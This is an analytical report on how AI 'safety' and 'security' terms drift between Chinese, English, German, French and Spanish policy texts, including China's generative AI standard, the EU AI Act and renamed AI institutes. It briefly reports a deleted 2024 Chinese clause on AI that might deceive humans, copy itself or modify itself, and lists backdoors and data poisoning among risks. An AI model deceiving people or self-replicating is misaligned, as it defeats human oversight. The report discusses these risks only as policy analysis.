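# How AI safety terms change meaning between Chinese, English and EU policy texts

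## The policy texts, their languages and their translators

Governments in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States describe the artificial intelligence (AI) they want in much the same words: safe, secure, controllable, trustworthy, reliable, human-centred. Many of their policy texts circulate in more than one language, and these words do not match one to one across languages. Someone who reads only the English version of a Chinese text, or the Chinese version of a European one, may misjudge what its author has promised.

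A Chinese standard from 2025 sets requirements for companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) to the public. Its title contains the word 安全 (ānquán), which covers both "safety" and "security". The drafters' own English title begins "Basic security requirements", but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, used "safety" when it translated the whole standard a year later. CSET's translators explain in a note to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) that the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, which English speakers call safety issues, rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

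Translation drift is a change in a term's meaning, scope or strength between language versions of a text, or between a text and its translation. How much it matters depends first on the kind of text.

### Kinds of document

The policy texts with the most authority are binding laws. The EU's main text is Regulation 2024/1689, the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. China's rules are in several texts. The national legislature passes laws such as the Cybersecurity Law, and ministries issue measures under them. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in China.

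China's 2025 technical standard, GB/T 45654, does not bind companies by itself, since "GB/T" marks a recommended standard. But its drafters write that it supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to meet it. The drafting group included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese developers compete so hard. In the EU, standards bodies write "harmonised standards" for the AI Act. Companies may ignore these standards, but those that follow them are legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standards cover.

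Frameworks are even less binding. China's AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in September 2024, and version 2.0 (Framework 2.0) followed a year later. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework is a technical document of the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which also administers the 2025 standard. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats Framework 2.0 as showing how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks, so it is good evidence of official thinking but weak evidence that a duty exists. The American counterpart is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

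International declarations have a wide audience but little legal force. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU agreed on a description of the risks of advanced AI. The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on AI, and China set out its position in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Companies sign such texts too. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes an AI safety pledge that large Chinese developers released in Chinese and English in December 2024.

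### Who produces the language versions

The EU publishes its laws in 24 official languages, and each version has full legal force. The EU institutions employ their own translators. Lawyer-linguists, who are trained in both law and translation, compare the versions before publication. The United Nations works in six languages, including Chinese and English, and its language staff keep a public term database, UNTERM. Other translators also use UNTERM, and the American Translators Association (ATA) lists it for people who work between Chinese and English, along with a Chinese state database and CSET's glossary.

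China's foreign ministry issues English versions of its diplomatic initiatives, and Xinhua, the state news agency, carries English versions of speeches and policy documents. Standards bodies also translate. Framework 2.0 came out in both languages, with the English after the Chinese, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes (SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards). In the strict sense, a translation is official only if it comes from the body that wrote the text, so the foreign ministry's English version of its own initiative is official, but Xinhua's English version of a ministry's regulation is not, even though Xinhua belongs to the state.

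China's official translators use databases that give one approved English equivalent for each phrase. Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China's translated foreign affairs discourse* describes two of them: China Keywords, from 2014, and a larger terminology database for foreign affairs, from 2018. Some entries prescribe the translation of whole sentences. The author, a translation researcher, accepts that such lists reduce errors, but argues that officials have come to treat literal translation as proof of loyalty, and that this leaves foreign readers worse off. "A moderately prosperous society in all respects" is faithful to the Chinese but leaves an English speaker unsure whether the society is rich. Fixed equivalents do make back-translation dependable for anyone comparing versions, since translating the English term back into Chinese should give the original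 word.

Translators outside the Chinese state have more freedom, and several have explained how they use it. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager and the editor of its version of the 2025 standard, tries to translate each Chinese term with the same English word every time. In *Translating Qiangguo into English*, Murphy describes an exception, 强国 (qiángguó), literally "strong country". The word occurs 15 times in a Communist Party planning document that Murphy translated in 2020, and 14 of those uses concern a single field such as trade or sport. Murphy first translated it as "superpower", but foreign-policy scholars objected. Chinese writers have a separate word for superpowers, 超级大国, which they use as a reproach and never apply to China. If Chinese leaders ever claimed that status, English readers used to seeing "superpower" would miss the change. Murphy now writes "world power" for a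 country's overall standing and "powerhouse" for a single field, and names 安全 as another word that needs more than one English equivalent.

In the same essay, Murphy translates a slogan as "Two Centennial Objectives", while the Chinese state database gives "the Two Centenary Goals" as the standard translation. That difference does not affect the meaning, but the choice of English word for 安全 can. In a note to CSET's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, the translators say they render the word as "safety", "security" or both, at their discretion. The 2025 standard has two companion standards, one on labelling data and one on training data, and the Chinese titles of both drafts end in 安全规范. CSET's translation calls one "Safety Specifications" and the other "Security Specifications" in the same sentence. A reader who does not know Chinese would think they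 were two different kinds of rule. Murphy also maintains the public *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, which lists alternative translations and the date each entry was last changed, so readers can trace at least some choices.

DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, translated 安全 as "security" rather than "safety" nearly throughout *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019). More than 40 scholars, students and analysts had contributed to the project by the time of Stanford's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. "Security" suits much of the white paper, which deals with network attacks, censorship and national security. It suits the rest less well. For example, the paper lists unemployment caused by automation under "societal security risks", though few English speakers would call that a security problem.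 DigiChina's translators sometimes printed a plausible alternative beside their chosen term, as in "Indigenous [or 'Independent'] Innovation".

China Law Translate works more like an open encyclopaedia. Jeremy Daum founded the site in 2013. He is still a contributing editor and is now a senior fellow at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, according to The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing Is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025). In an interview for China Law & Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (2015), Daum said that volunteers translate each law sentence by sentence, any reader can change a sentence, and the site keeps every earlier version. One aim was to give translators a forum to agree on common English for legal terms that exist only in China. Daum did not guarantee accuracy and relied on readers to correct mistakes, though only about 1 percent of visitors had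 ever opened the editing panel. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, similarly warns readers of its own translation project that translation often requires "subjective judgments".

Outside translations also arrive late. By the dates in CSET (2025), CSET's translation of the draft data-labelling standard appeared almost 19 months after the Chinese draft. China had issued the final standard by then, but CSET had still not seen a public copy of the full text in December 2025. The English may therefore differ from the rule in force because it translates a draft, rather than because of a translator's error.

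### The parallel glossaries

One project compared terms instead of translating them. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have convened an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, the two teams discussed six terms, including autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that they compared the definitions each government's agencies had already published and did not look for a shared one.

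Each side then wrote its own list. The American list, Brookings (2024), was published on 30 August 2024. It draws where it can on government sources such as the Pentagon's military dictionary, but presents no definition as official. The Chinese list, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), draws on military dictionaries, national standards and government position papers. It also notes where an American term has no exact counterpart. The nearest Chinese term to "chain of command" is "command relationship", and "meaningful human control" is a phrase from scholars' papers, not an official military term.

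The teams turned to risk in February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they proposed 20 terms and each team defined nine of them. Both lists appeared that March. One more term, "loss of control", followed on 20 January 2026. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), the Chinese researchers begin their entry by saying that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, the dialogue had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, and the two countries' leaders had agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

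The result is two separate lists, although Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, an article for China Daily, calls it a "shared glossary" that provides a common framework. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant whom Xu quotes, better describes the purpose as understanding why the two sides define things differently. The lists are also affected by translation. In the English edition of its 2024 list, the Chinese team draws twice on China's position on autonomous weapons. In one passage, weapons should be used "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably"; in the other, they should be "secure, reliable, manageable". Readers can't tell from the English whether the Chinese wording behind the two passages differs.

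### Where drift comes from

Some changes in meaning occur because one language lacks separate words for a distinction that another makes. Chinese uses 安全 for both safety and security, so an English translator has to write "safety", "security" or both, and this adds a decision that the Chinese author never made. A translator's note can warn the reader about the problem but can't remove it.

A translator's choice is a separate source of drift, because it can change the meaning even where the vocabulary is adequate. Murphy wrote "superpower", for example, when "world power" was available in English. Often both sources contribute. With the 2025 standard, the gap in vocabulary forced a choice, and the Chinese drafters and CSET chose differently.

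A change in meaning is hardest to notice when a word is translated accurately but the rules behind it differ. "Safety" is a defensible choice in CSET's translation of the 2025 standard. But CSET points out that the safety risks in China's generative AI standards include answers about China's political system and history that the Communist Party finds objectionable, as well as biased algorithms and leaked personal data. An engineer in London who reads "model safety" will not expect the term to cover political answers. Bandurski, Drinhausen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoding China Dictionary* that the Party deliberately took over words such as "democracy" and "human rights" from international usage and redefined them until they no longer threatened its power. Their argument concerns political vocabulary, so applying it to AI terms requires separate evidence for each one. They also mention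 AI safety among the fields where Chinese policy is not simply repressive.

Observers disagree about how closely the Chinese use of "AI safety" matches the international one. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese policymakers define the term loosely and that it has begun to include international concerns, including existential risk. The China Media Project warns against assuming that the shared phrase reflects a shared view. Both can be right, because a term can cover new risks and still cover the old ones. A better translation would not settle the matter, because the dispute is about the rules rather than the word.

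### When a difference changes a commitment

A commitment is something a text says its author will or must do, specific enough for someone else to check. In a law the duty usually falls on companies or agencies, and the state's own commitment is to hold them to it. A difference in wording changes a commitment if it changes the answer to at least one of four questions:

- Who must act?
- What must they do?
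- When does the duty apply?
- How does anyone check it?

The 2025 standard's requirements are the same whichever English title is used, though "security" may mislead a reader about its subject. Service providers must sample a data source before and after collecting from it, and must reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90 percent of the outputs in a test sample must be free of the 31 risks listed in one appendix, and another appendix describes the tests.

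Policy texts often contain no commitment that a change of wording could affect. The official English version of the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) reproduces, has "safety" in its title and opens its principles with a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". Swapping "safety" and "security" here would not oblige anyone to do anything by any date.

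CSET's translators use "shall" for most duties in the 2025 standard, but "should" for storing safety training data separately from other data. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, a distinction that Chinese drafters make with 应 and 宜. A translator who wrote "shall" in both places would turn a recommendation in the Chinese text into a duty for companies.

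## Safe and secure: two English words, one Chinese word

English-speaking engineers treat safety and security as separate properties. A system is safe if it does not harm its surroundings, and secure if threats in its surroundings cannot harm it. Chinese writers use 安全 for both, and the English word a translator picks affects which problems readers think a rule covers.

### Two definitions

*此安全非彼安全* ("Not All 安全 Is the Same"; Zhao, 2026), written mainly for Chinese engineers, traces the distinction between safety and security through international standards. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a safe system may still injure someone if this is rare or minor enough. The harm may come from a broken part, a design error, a sensor that performs badly in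 fog or a foreseeable user mistake, and the definition does not require an attacker.

ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. This means that only authorised people can read the information, nobody can alter it without permission, and it is available when needed. Zhao notes that this definition covers only information. Security in general also includes guarding buildings, vetting suppliers and protecting the model itself.

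Zhao borrows a short rule from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby: safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system. Each can affect the other. A cyberattack can disable a train's brakes, and a remote diagnostic link that engineers added for safety can give attackers a way in.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead draw the line by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. The two tests usually give the same answer, but they can differ on misuse. Suppose someone tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code that damages other people's computers. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, this is a safety problem because the damage passes from the system to its surroundings. Lin and colleagues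 class it as a security problem because someone caused it on purpose. They also note that the 2025 International AI Safety Report counts malicious use under safety. English speakers therefore have no agreed boundary between safety and security, even though they have a word for each.

### What 安全 covers

Many terms built on "safe" and "secure" also become the same in Chinese. The table gives examples from Zhao and the replacements the paper proposes.

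| English | Chinese with 安全 for both | Zhao's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety; AI security | 人工智能安全 | 人工智能安全; 人工智能安保 |
| safety risk; security risk | 安全风险 | 安全风险; 安保风险 |
| safety case; security case | 安全论证 | 安全论证; 安保论证 |
| safety-security co-assurance | 安全-安全协同保证 | 安全-安保协同保障 |
| security-informed safety | 安全知悉的安全 | 安保知情安全 |

The last two rows name fields of research into how safety and security affect each other. Translating both words as 安全 turns the field names into roughly "safety-safety co-assurance" and "safety-informed safety".

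Chinese authors often use longer compounds to remove the ambiguity. 功能安全 is functional safety, which means that a machine's protective functions work even when parts fail. 网络安全 is cybersecurity and 数据安全 is data security. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, contrasts 人工智能安全 with "traditional" 网络安全 and 数据安全, and finds that AI risks take more varied forms and are harder to test for. But 人工智能安全 only adds "AI" to 安全, so it may mean AI safety, AI security or both.

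A compound can still be ambiguous. For example, 系统安全 can mean system safety or system security. Chinese also has no settled word for security as a whole, the category that includes cybersecurity, data security and physical security. Official English titles don't always translate the compounds literally. Three Chinese standards for connected and electric vehicles use 信息安全, literally "information security", in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English ones.

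### The proposal to use 安保

Zhao argues that the shared word can hide dangers, using the example of a self-driving car. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. It claims to have a countermeasure for every hazardous situation it has identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the car's perception system, which affects what the car detects. The attack begins as a security problem, but it also defeats the safety claim.

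A review team that works in English may have a safety specialist and a security specialist, each with a separate checklist. If the Chinese review documents call everything a 安全问题 ("safety problem" or "security problem"), the reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis is complete, and not who could attack the car, how well the signature check works or who supplies the update software. Zhao argues that Chinese engineers have to work out the difference from context every time, because their forms, course titles and databases do not record it. Zhao does not claim that they are unaware of it.

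The remedy is to keep 安全 for safety and use 安保 (ānbǎo) for security. 安保 already means protection against hostile people, as in the name of a joint mechanism that the Chinese embassy in Peru set up with the Peruvian police to protect Chinese citizens and companies. Zhao rejects 安防 because it suggests burglar alarms and surveillance cameras, and 保密性 because it covers only confidentiality.

Zhao considers three objections:

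- **Usage is too settled to change.** Zhao calls this the strongest objection, since 网络安全 and 数据安全 are in the titles of national laws. The reply is that authors can leave official names alone and start with new papers, textbooks and glossaries, giving the official term first and the new one beside it. Zhao adds that settled usage makes the change more urgent, because the ambiguity spreads into templates and checklists where no context can resolve it.
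- **安保 does not sound like a computing term.** Zhao replies that "firewall" and "sandbox" did not either, and that a word associated with public protection is a useful reminder that security involves more than cryptography.
- **Safety and security are too intertwined to separate.** Zhao compares them with causes and symptoms in medicine, which also affect each other but still need separate names. Engineers can only study how an attack leads to an accident if they can tell the attack from the accident.

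The replies to the second and third objections are convincing. The reply to the first shows the proposal's limits for policy, because laws, standards and institutions would keep their names, and those are the texts foreign governments read. Zhao also gives little evidence that the shared word causes harm. The car example is hypothetical, and Zhao cites no real Chinese review that missed an attack because of the vocabulary. Lin and colleagues' account of English usage suggests a second word would help only if people agreed on what it covered.

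### How translators choose

Translators into English cannot wait for Chinese usage to change, so they have to choose between "safety" and "security" themselves. Back-translation cannot show whether they chose correctly, because both words translate back to 安全.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), China's standard for generative AI from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, has 安全 twice in its Chinese title. The word appears first in the name of the series (网络安全技术, "cybersecurity technology") and then in the name of the standard itself. CSET uses "cybersecurity" for the first and "safety" for the second, where the drafters use "security". Both choices for the second are defensible. "Safety" fits the standard's focus on accidents, while "security" is supported by the fact that a cybersecurity committee administers the standard and by its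 introduction, which describes the dangers of generative AI as new cybersecurity risks.

CSET's version uses both "safety" and "security". In it, code and development tools must undergo "security audits", and people who label data should be able to identify "safety and security risks". Readers can follow these changes in wording using CSET's note, but the drafters' English title has no such note.

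The same committee, TC260, had already chosen "safety" for the official English title of its best-known document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). But the first heading in the document's outline of the framework translates 安全风险 as "Safety and security risks", using two English words for 安全, and a later passage refers to "safety and security risk governance". Elsewhere "safety" is the general term. The chapter on "AI's inherent safety risks" includes stolen algorithms, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and inputs designed to fool a model, all of which English-speaking engineers would call security problems. The translators use "security" mostly for data, computing infrastructure, supply chains and the state.

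The Chinese titles of the committee's framework and its standard both use 安全. In English, the framework's title had "safety" in September 2024, and the standard's had "security" in April 2025. An analyst who read only the English might see a shift in Chinese policy from accidents to attacks, which the Chinese titles do not support.

Chinese academics also mix the two words. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance and Development Trend Research* (Gui, 2024) uses "safety governance" and "endogenous security characteristics" in one sentence of its English abstract, where "safety" and "security" both translate 安全. The article is by a researcher at a Chinese government centre that tests information security.

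Some foreign analysts translate 安全 with both words. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions doing similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, generally writes "safety/security" when translating the titles of Chinese sources. This is accurate but hard to do consistently. In April 2025 China's Minister of State Security, who runs the civilian intelligence service, wrote that new technologies must be 安全, reliable and controllable. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, first translated the word as "safe/secure". A few lines later it translated the slogan as "safe, reliable, and controllable", and interpreted the minister's use of it as a sign of concern about losing control of AI.

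That reading is possible, but "secure" would have suggested a different one. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that the Communist Party had historically used the slogan mainly to refer to national security and sovereign control over AI, rather than the technical safety of systems. An intelligence minister's essay on national security probably uses the older meaning.

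### One sentence, two readings

In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, which traditionally deals with economic reform, and adopted a resolution containing some 300 reforms. One line reads 加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度. In the official English version, which Bit Wise prints beside the Chinese in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, the Party promises to strengthen the cybersecurity system and "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

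The Chinese text uses 安全 in both halves. 网络安全 has a fixed English equivalent, "cybersecurity", but 人工智能安全 has none, so the translators had to interpret it. A literal translation of the second half is "establish an AI 安全 supervision system". The English version adds "to ensure", which makes safety the purpose of the system rather than its subject.

Other published versions vary the rest of the phrase but also use "safety". AI Safety in China has "oversight systems to ensure AI safety", and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* has an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The second version is stronger because "regulation" suggests binding rules and "oversight" may not. According to Bit Wise, Sheehan called the line the clearest sign yet that concern about AI safety had reached the Party's top leaders. "AI security" would have been an equally literal translation, but far fewer foreign readers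 would have drawn that conclusion from it.

The choice of word would also affect what a regulator did, for example when inspecting a company whose AI model recommends drug doses to hospitals.

If 安全 means safety, the inspectors look for ways the model could harm patients by accident. They ask the company to list possible errors and estimate how often each would happen and how badly it would hurt someone. They test the model on patients who are rare in its training data, such as small children, and check whether a doctor would notice a wrong dose. The company passes if the remaining risk is tolerable. It must then report accidents and near misses.

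If 安全 means security, the inspectors first ask who might attack the system, such as a thief who wants patient records or an employee with a grudge. They hire specialists to try to break in. They check who can change the model, whether the hospital's computers reject unsigned updates and where the software came from. The company passes if it has blocked the known routes of attack and fixes new weaknesses quickly. After passing, it must report breaches.

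A company could pass a safety inspection and fail a security inspection, or the reverse. A model that is well defended against attackers but regularly gives children too much of a drug would pass the security inspection. An accurate model that anyone could alter with a default password might pass a safety inspection that did not consider attackers.

The resolution's context supports both readings. The line is in a passage on public security that also deals with workplace accidents, disaster relief and food and drug safety, which favours "safety". But the passage belongs to a chapter on national security, which favours "security". Chinese regulators' later actions also fit both readings, because the 2025 standard requires companies to test their models' outputs and regularly inspect the models for backdoors.

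The most accurate English would therefore be "AI safety and security". The official translators used a similar pair nearby, translating the single term 生物安全 as "biosafety and biosecurity". Their wording for AI is narrower than the Chinese. A system that only inspected companies' defences against attack could fulfil the Chinese sentence but not the English one. For now, this difference matters little in practice. Bit Wise describes the resolution as aspirational, and although the resolution sets a 2029 deadline for its reforms, the line about AI does not say who must build the system or what it must contain.

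### German, French and Spanish

German, French and Spanish have a similar overlap. The English text of the AI Act mostly uses "safety" for the protection of people and "cybersecurity" for a system's resistance to attack. In the German, French and Spanish versions, which are equally binding, most of the terms for these two ideas come from a single word in each language.

| English | German | French | Spanish |
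|---|---|---|---|
| safety | Sicherheit | sécurité | seguridad |
| safety component | Sicherheitsbauteil | composant de sécurité | componente de seguridad |
| cybersecurity | Cybersicherheit | cybersécurité | ciberseguridad |
| national security | nationale Sicherheit | sécurité nationale | seguridad nacional |
| civil aviation security | Sicherheit in der Zivilluftfahrt | sûreté de l'aviation civile | seguridad de la aviación civil |

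This usually causes no trouble because the rest of the compound makes the meaning clear, as it does in 网络安全. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and the German term, *Cybersicherheit*, clearly doesn't mean protection against accidents. The Act also defines some terms, including "safety component", which is a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or their property. This definition limits what the German term *Sicherheitsbauteil* can mean.

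French has a second word, *sûreté*, but it does not consistently match either English word. In aviation, *sûreté* means security, or protection against hijackers and bombs, and *sécurité* means safety. The Act's list of related EU laws uses both, with *sûreté* in the regulation on aviation security and *sécurité* in the name of the EU's aviation safety agency. French nuclear law reverses these meanings, so *sûreté nucléaire* is nuclear safety.

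The single word can be ambiguous where it stands alone. Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for "medical or safety reasons". The German text has *Sicherheitsgründe* for "safety reasons", the French has reasons *de sécurité* and the Spanish has *motivos de seguridad*. Suppose a supermarket wants to scan its employees' faces for signs that they are about to steal. The supermarket has a weak case under the English text, since theft does not endanger anyone's safety. Its case is stronger in the other three languages, where "security reasons" is an ordinary meaning of the phrase and would normally include preventing theft.

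Here the wording could decide whether a company's practice is legal. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 address this by limiting the exception to the protection of life and health, which excludes protecting property against theft or fraud. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how lawmakers can close such a gap by specifying which harms count, without changing the text of the law.

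### The renamed institutes

A change from "safety" to "security" in English is hard to show in Chinese. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and made national security and criminal misuse central to its work. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, but the government said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

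"Security" has a broader meaning in the British institute's name than it does for engineers. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts agreed that AI security meant protecting models from hacking, data breaches and poisoned data. They disagreed about AI safety, which for some meant only that a system works reliably and for others included bias and deepfakes. The British institute studies how criminals and hostile states might use AI to harm people, for example by developing chemical weapons or committing fraud. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, that is a safety question because the harm passes from the system to the world. Much of the institute's name change therefore consisted of moving misuse from "safety" to "security".

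The new name signaled different priorities. Axios noted that a narrower approach might leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions. Yet some of what people had called safety work continued, including efforts to stop AI from generating images of child sexual abuse. In July 2025 the institute also launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Alignment is a safety problem under either definition. The renaming itself neither added nor removed any duties for AI companies.

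The usual Chinese translation of "AI Safety Institute" is 人工智能安全研究所, which is also the literal translation of "AI Security Institute". A Chinese newspaper that translated both names could not show how the institute's name had changed. Zhao opens the paper with this name change and leaves both names in English even in the Chinese text. With the proposed vocabulary, the new name would be 人工智能安保研究所.

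The American renaming is easier to translate. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" without replacing it with "security". The Chinese translation, 人工智能标准与创新中心, does not contain 安全, so a Chinese reader can see that the name has changed. Neither the English nor the Chinese name shows that the centre still works on security. The department told it to concentrate on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

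## What counts as safe in Chinese, EU, British and American rules

Even where translators agree on the word "safety", the requirements for developers differ. A company offering a chatbot to the public in China has to show that its model rarely produces any of 31 kinds of content. In the EU, the same company has few safety duties unless its model is very powerful or someone uses it for a high-risk purpose such as recruitment. Britain and the United States have no general test that a chatbot must pass before launch.

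### China's generative AI standard

The 2025 standard, GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. One appendix lists the 31 risks in five groups. The table keeps the appendix's order and adds the minimum number of test questions and keywords that a company needs for each risk.

| Group | Risks | First risk in the group | Questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to subvert state power | 50 | 200 |
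| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnic discrimination | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's physical or mental health | 20 | No minimum |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content | 20 | No minimum |

Many of these risks would worry regulators anywhere. The political group includes terrorism, violence and pornography as well as separatism and damage to the national image, and the group on other people's rights includes privacy and defamation. But harm to someone's health is only 23rd on the list, and grossly inaccurate content is 30th. The drafters do not call the order a ranking, but the minimum numbers of questions and keywords they set largely follow it.

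A company preparing a chatbot goes through these steps, according to CSET's translation:

1. **Check the training data.** The company filters all of its data. Staff then check at least 4,000 random items by hand for each medium, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10 percent of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.
2. **Train the model.** The company treats the safety of the outputs as one of its main measures of quality. If it uses labelled examples to teach the model safe behaviour, a person reviews every one.
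3. **Build a question bank.** The bank has at least 2,000 questions that could draw out risky answers. It covers all 31 risks and every language and medium that the service supports, and the company updates it at least once a month.
4. **Test the outputs.** Staff judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 random questions from the bank, and software does the same. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks in both tests.
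5. **Test refusals.** The company needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the former and at most 5 percent of the latter.
6. **Monitor the service.** After launch, staff follow national policy and users' complaints, and the company repeats its safety assessment after every important update.

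The refusal test includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs" that a model should answer, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every political topic. The model has to discuss these subjects without producing the forbidden content.

The 90 percent mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk, which gives the political group extra weight. Suppose a company's bank has exactly 2,000 questions, with only the minimum of 140 on other people's rights. A model that failed all 140 but answered everything else acceptably would score about 93 percent and pass. The political group has a minimum of 400 questions, so a model that failed only those would score about 80 percent and fail.

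The standard matters because it is linked to filing. Under the 2023 Interim Measures, services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, count 238 generative AI services that filed with the Cyberspace Administration in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. They also report that the agency's specialist teams focused heavily on politically sensitive questions when auditing companies. A company with a good overall score could therefore still face problems over its handling of political topics. But Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may worry less about occasional slips by chatbots than about social media, because a chatbot's answer reaches one user and a post can reach millions.

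### What changed between the drafts

The standard went through four published versions in 18 months. TC260 released the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), in October of that year. In February 2024 the committee issued a finished version as a technical document, which CSET also translated. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed in May with a draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), and the final text came out in April 2025.

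The list of risks hardly changed, but how binding several provisions are did change. In the table, "required" and "recommended" mean that the main text uses "shall" and "should". A reference appendix contains guidance, while a normative appendix is part of the requirements.

| | October 2023 | February 2024 | May 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 risks | Normative appendix | Normative appendix | Reference appendix | Reference appendix |
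| Bank of 2,000 questions | Required | Recommended | Reference appendix | Reference appendix |
| Monthly update of the bank | Absent | Recommended | Reference appendix | Reference appendix |
| 90 percent pass mark | Required | Required | Reference appendix | Required |
| Clause on long-term risks | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Check on the supply of chips and software | Absent | Present | Present | Absent |

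The move to a reference appendix made little difference to the list of risks, because the 90 percent rule in the final standard's main text depends on that list. The move mattered more for the question bank, because a company with 1,800 questions could now argue that it meets the standard, although the officials who receive its filing might not agree.

The rule on accuracy also became weaker. Under the October 2023 text, a model's answers "shall not contain erroneous content", a standard no language model could have met. From February 2024, developers only had to use technical measures to reduce errors. The Interim Measures had already changed in a similar way. Singer and Sheehan describe how regulators proposed an "effectively impossible" standard of truth and accuracy in April 2023, then softened the text by July after scholars and companies objected.

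Two other requirements disappeared between February and May 2024. Developers who built on another company's model no longer had to choose one that had been through filing, and they no longer had to steer every conversation towards "positive" content.

The clause on long-term risks appeared only in the February 2024 version. Under it, service providers were to pay close attention to such risks and be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. They were also to focus on the danger that people might use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. Many Western researchers mean these risks when they talk about AI safety, so a foreign reader might see the deletion as a retreat.

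The deleted clause used "shall", but it had no test questions or pass mark. It was also in chapter four, and the safety assessment that companies had to carry out covered only chapters five to eight, so a company could not have failed the assessment by ignoring long-term risks. The drafters did not publish a reason for dropping the clause. They may have thought the subject belonged in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 released four months after the May draft.

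### What Framework 2.0 adds

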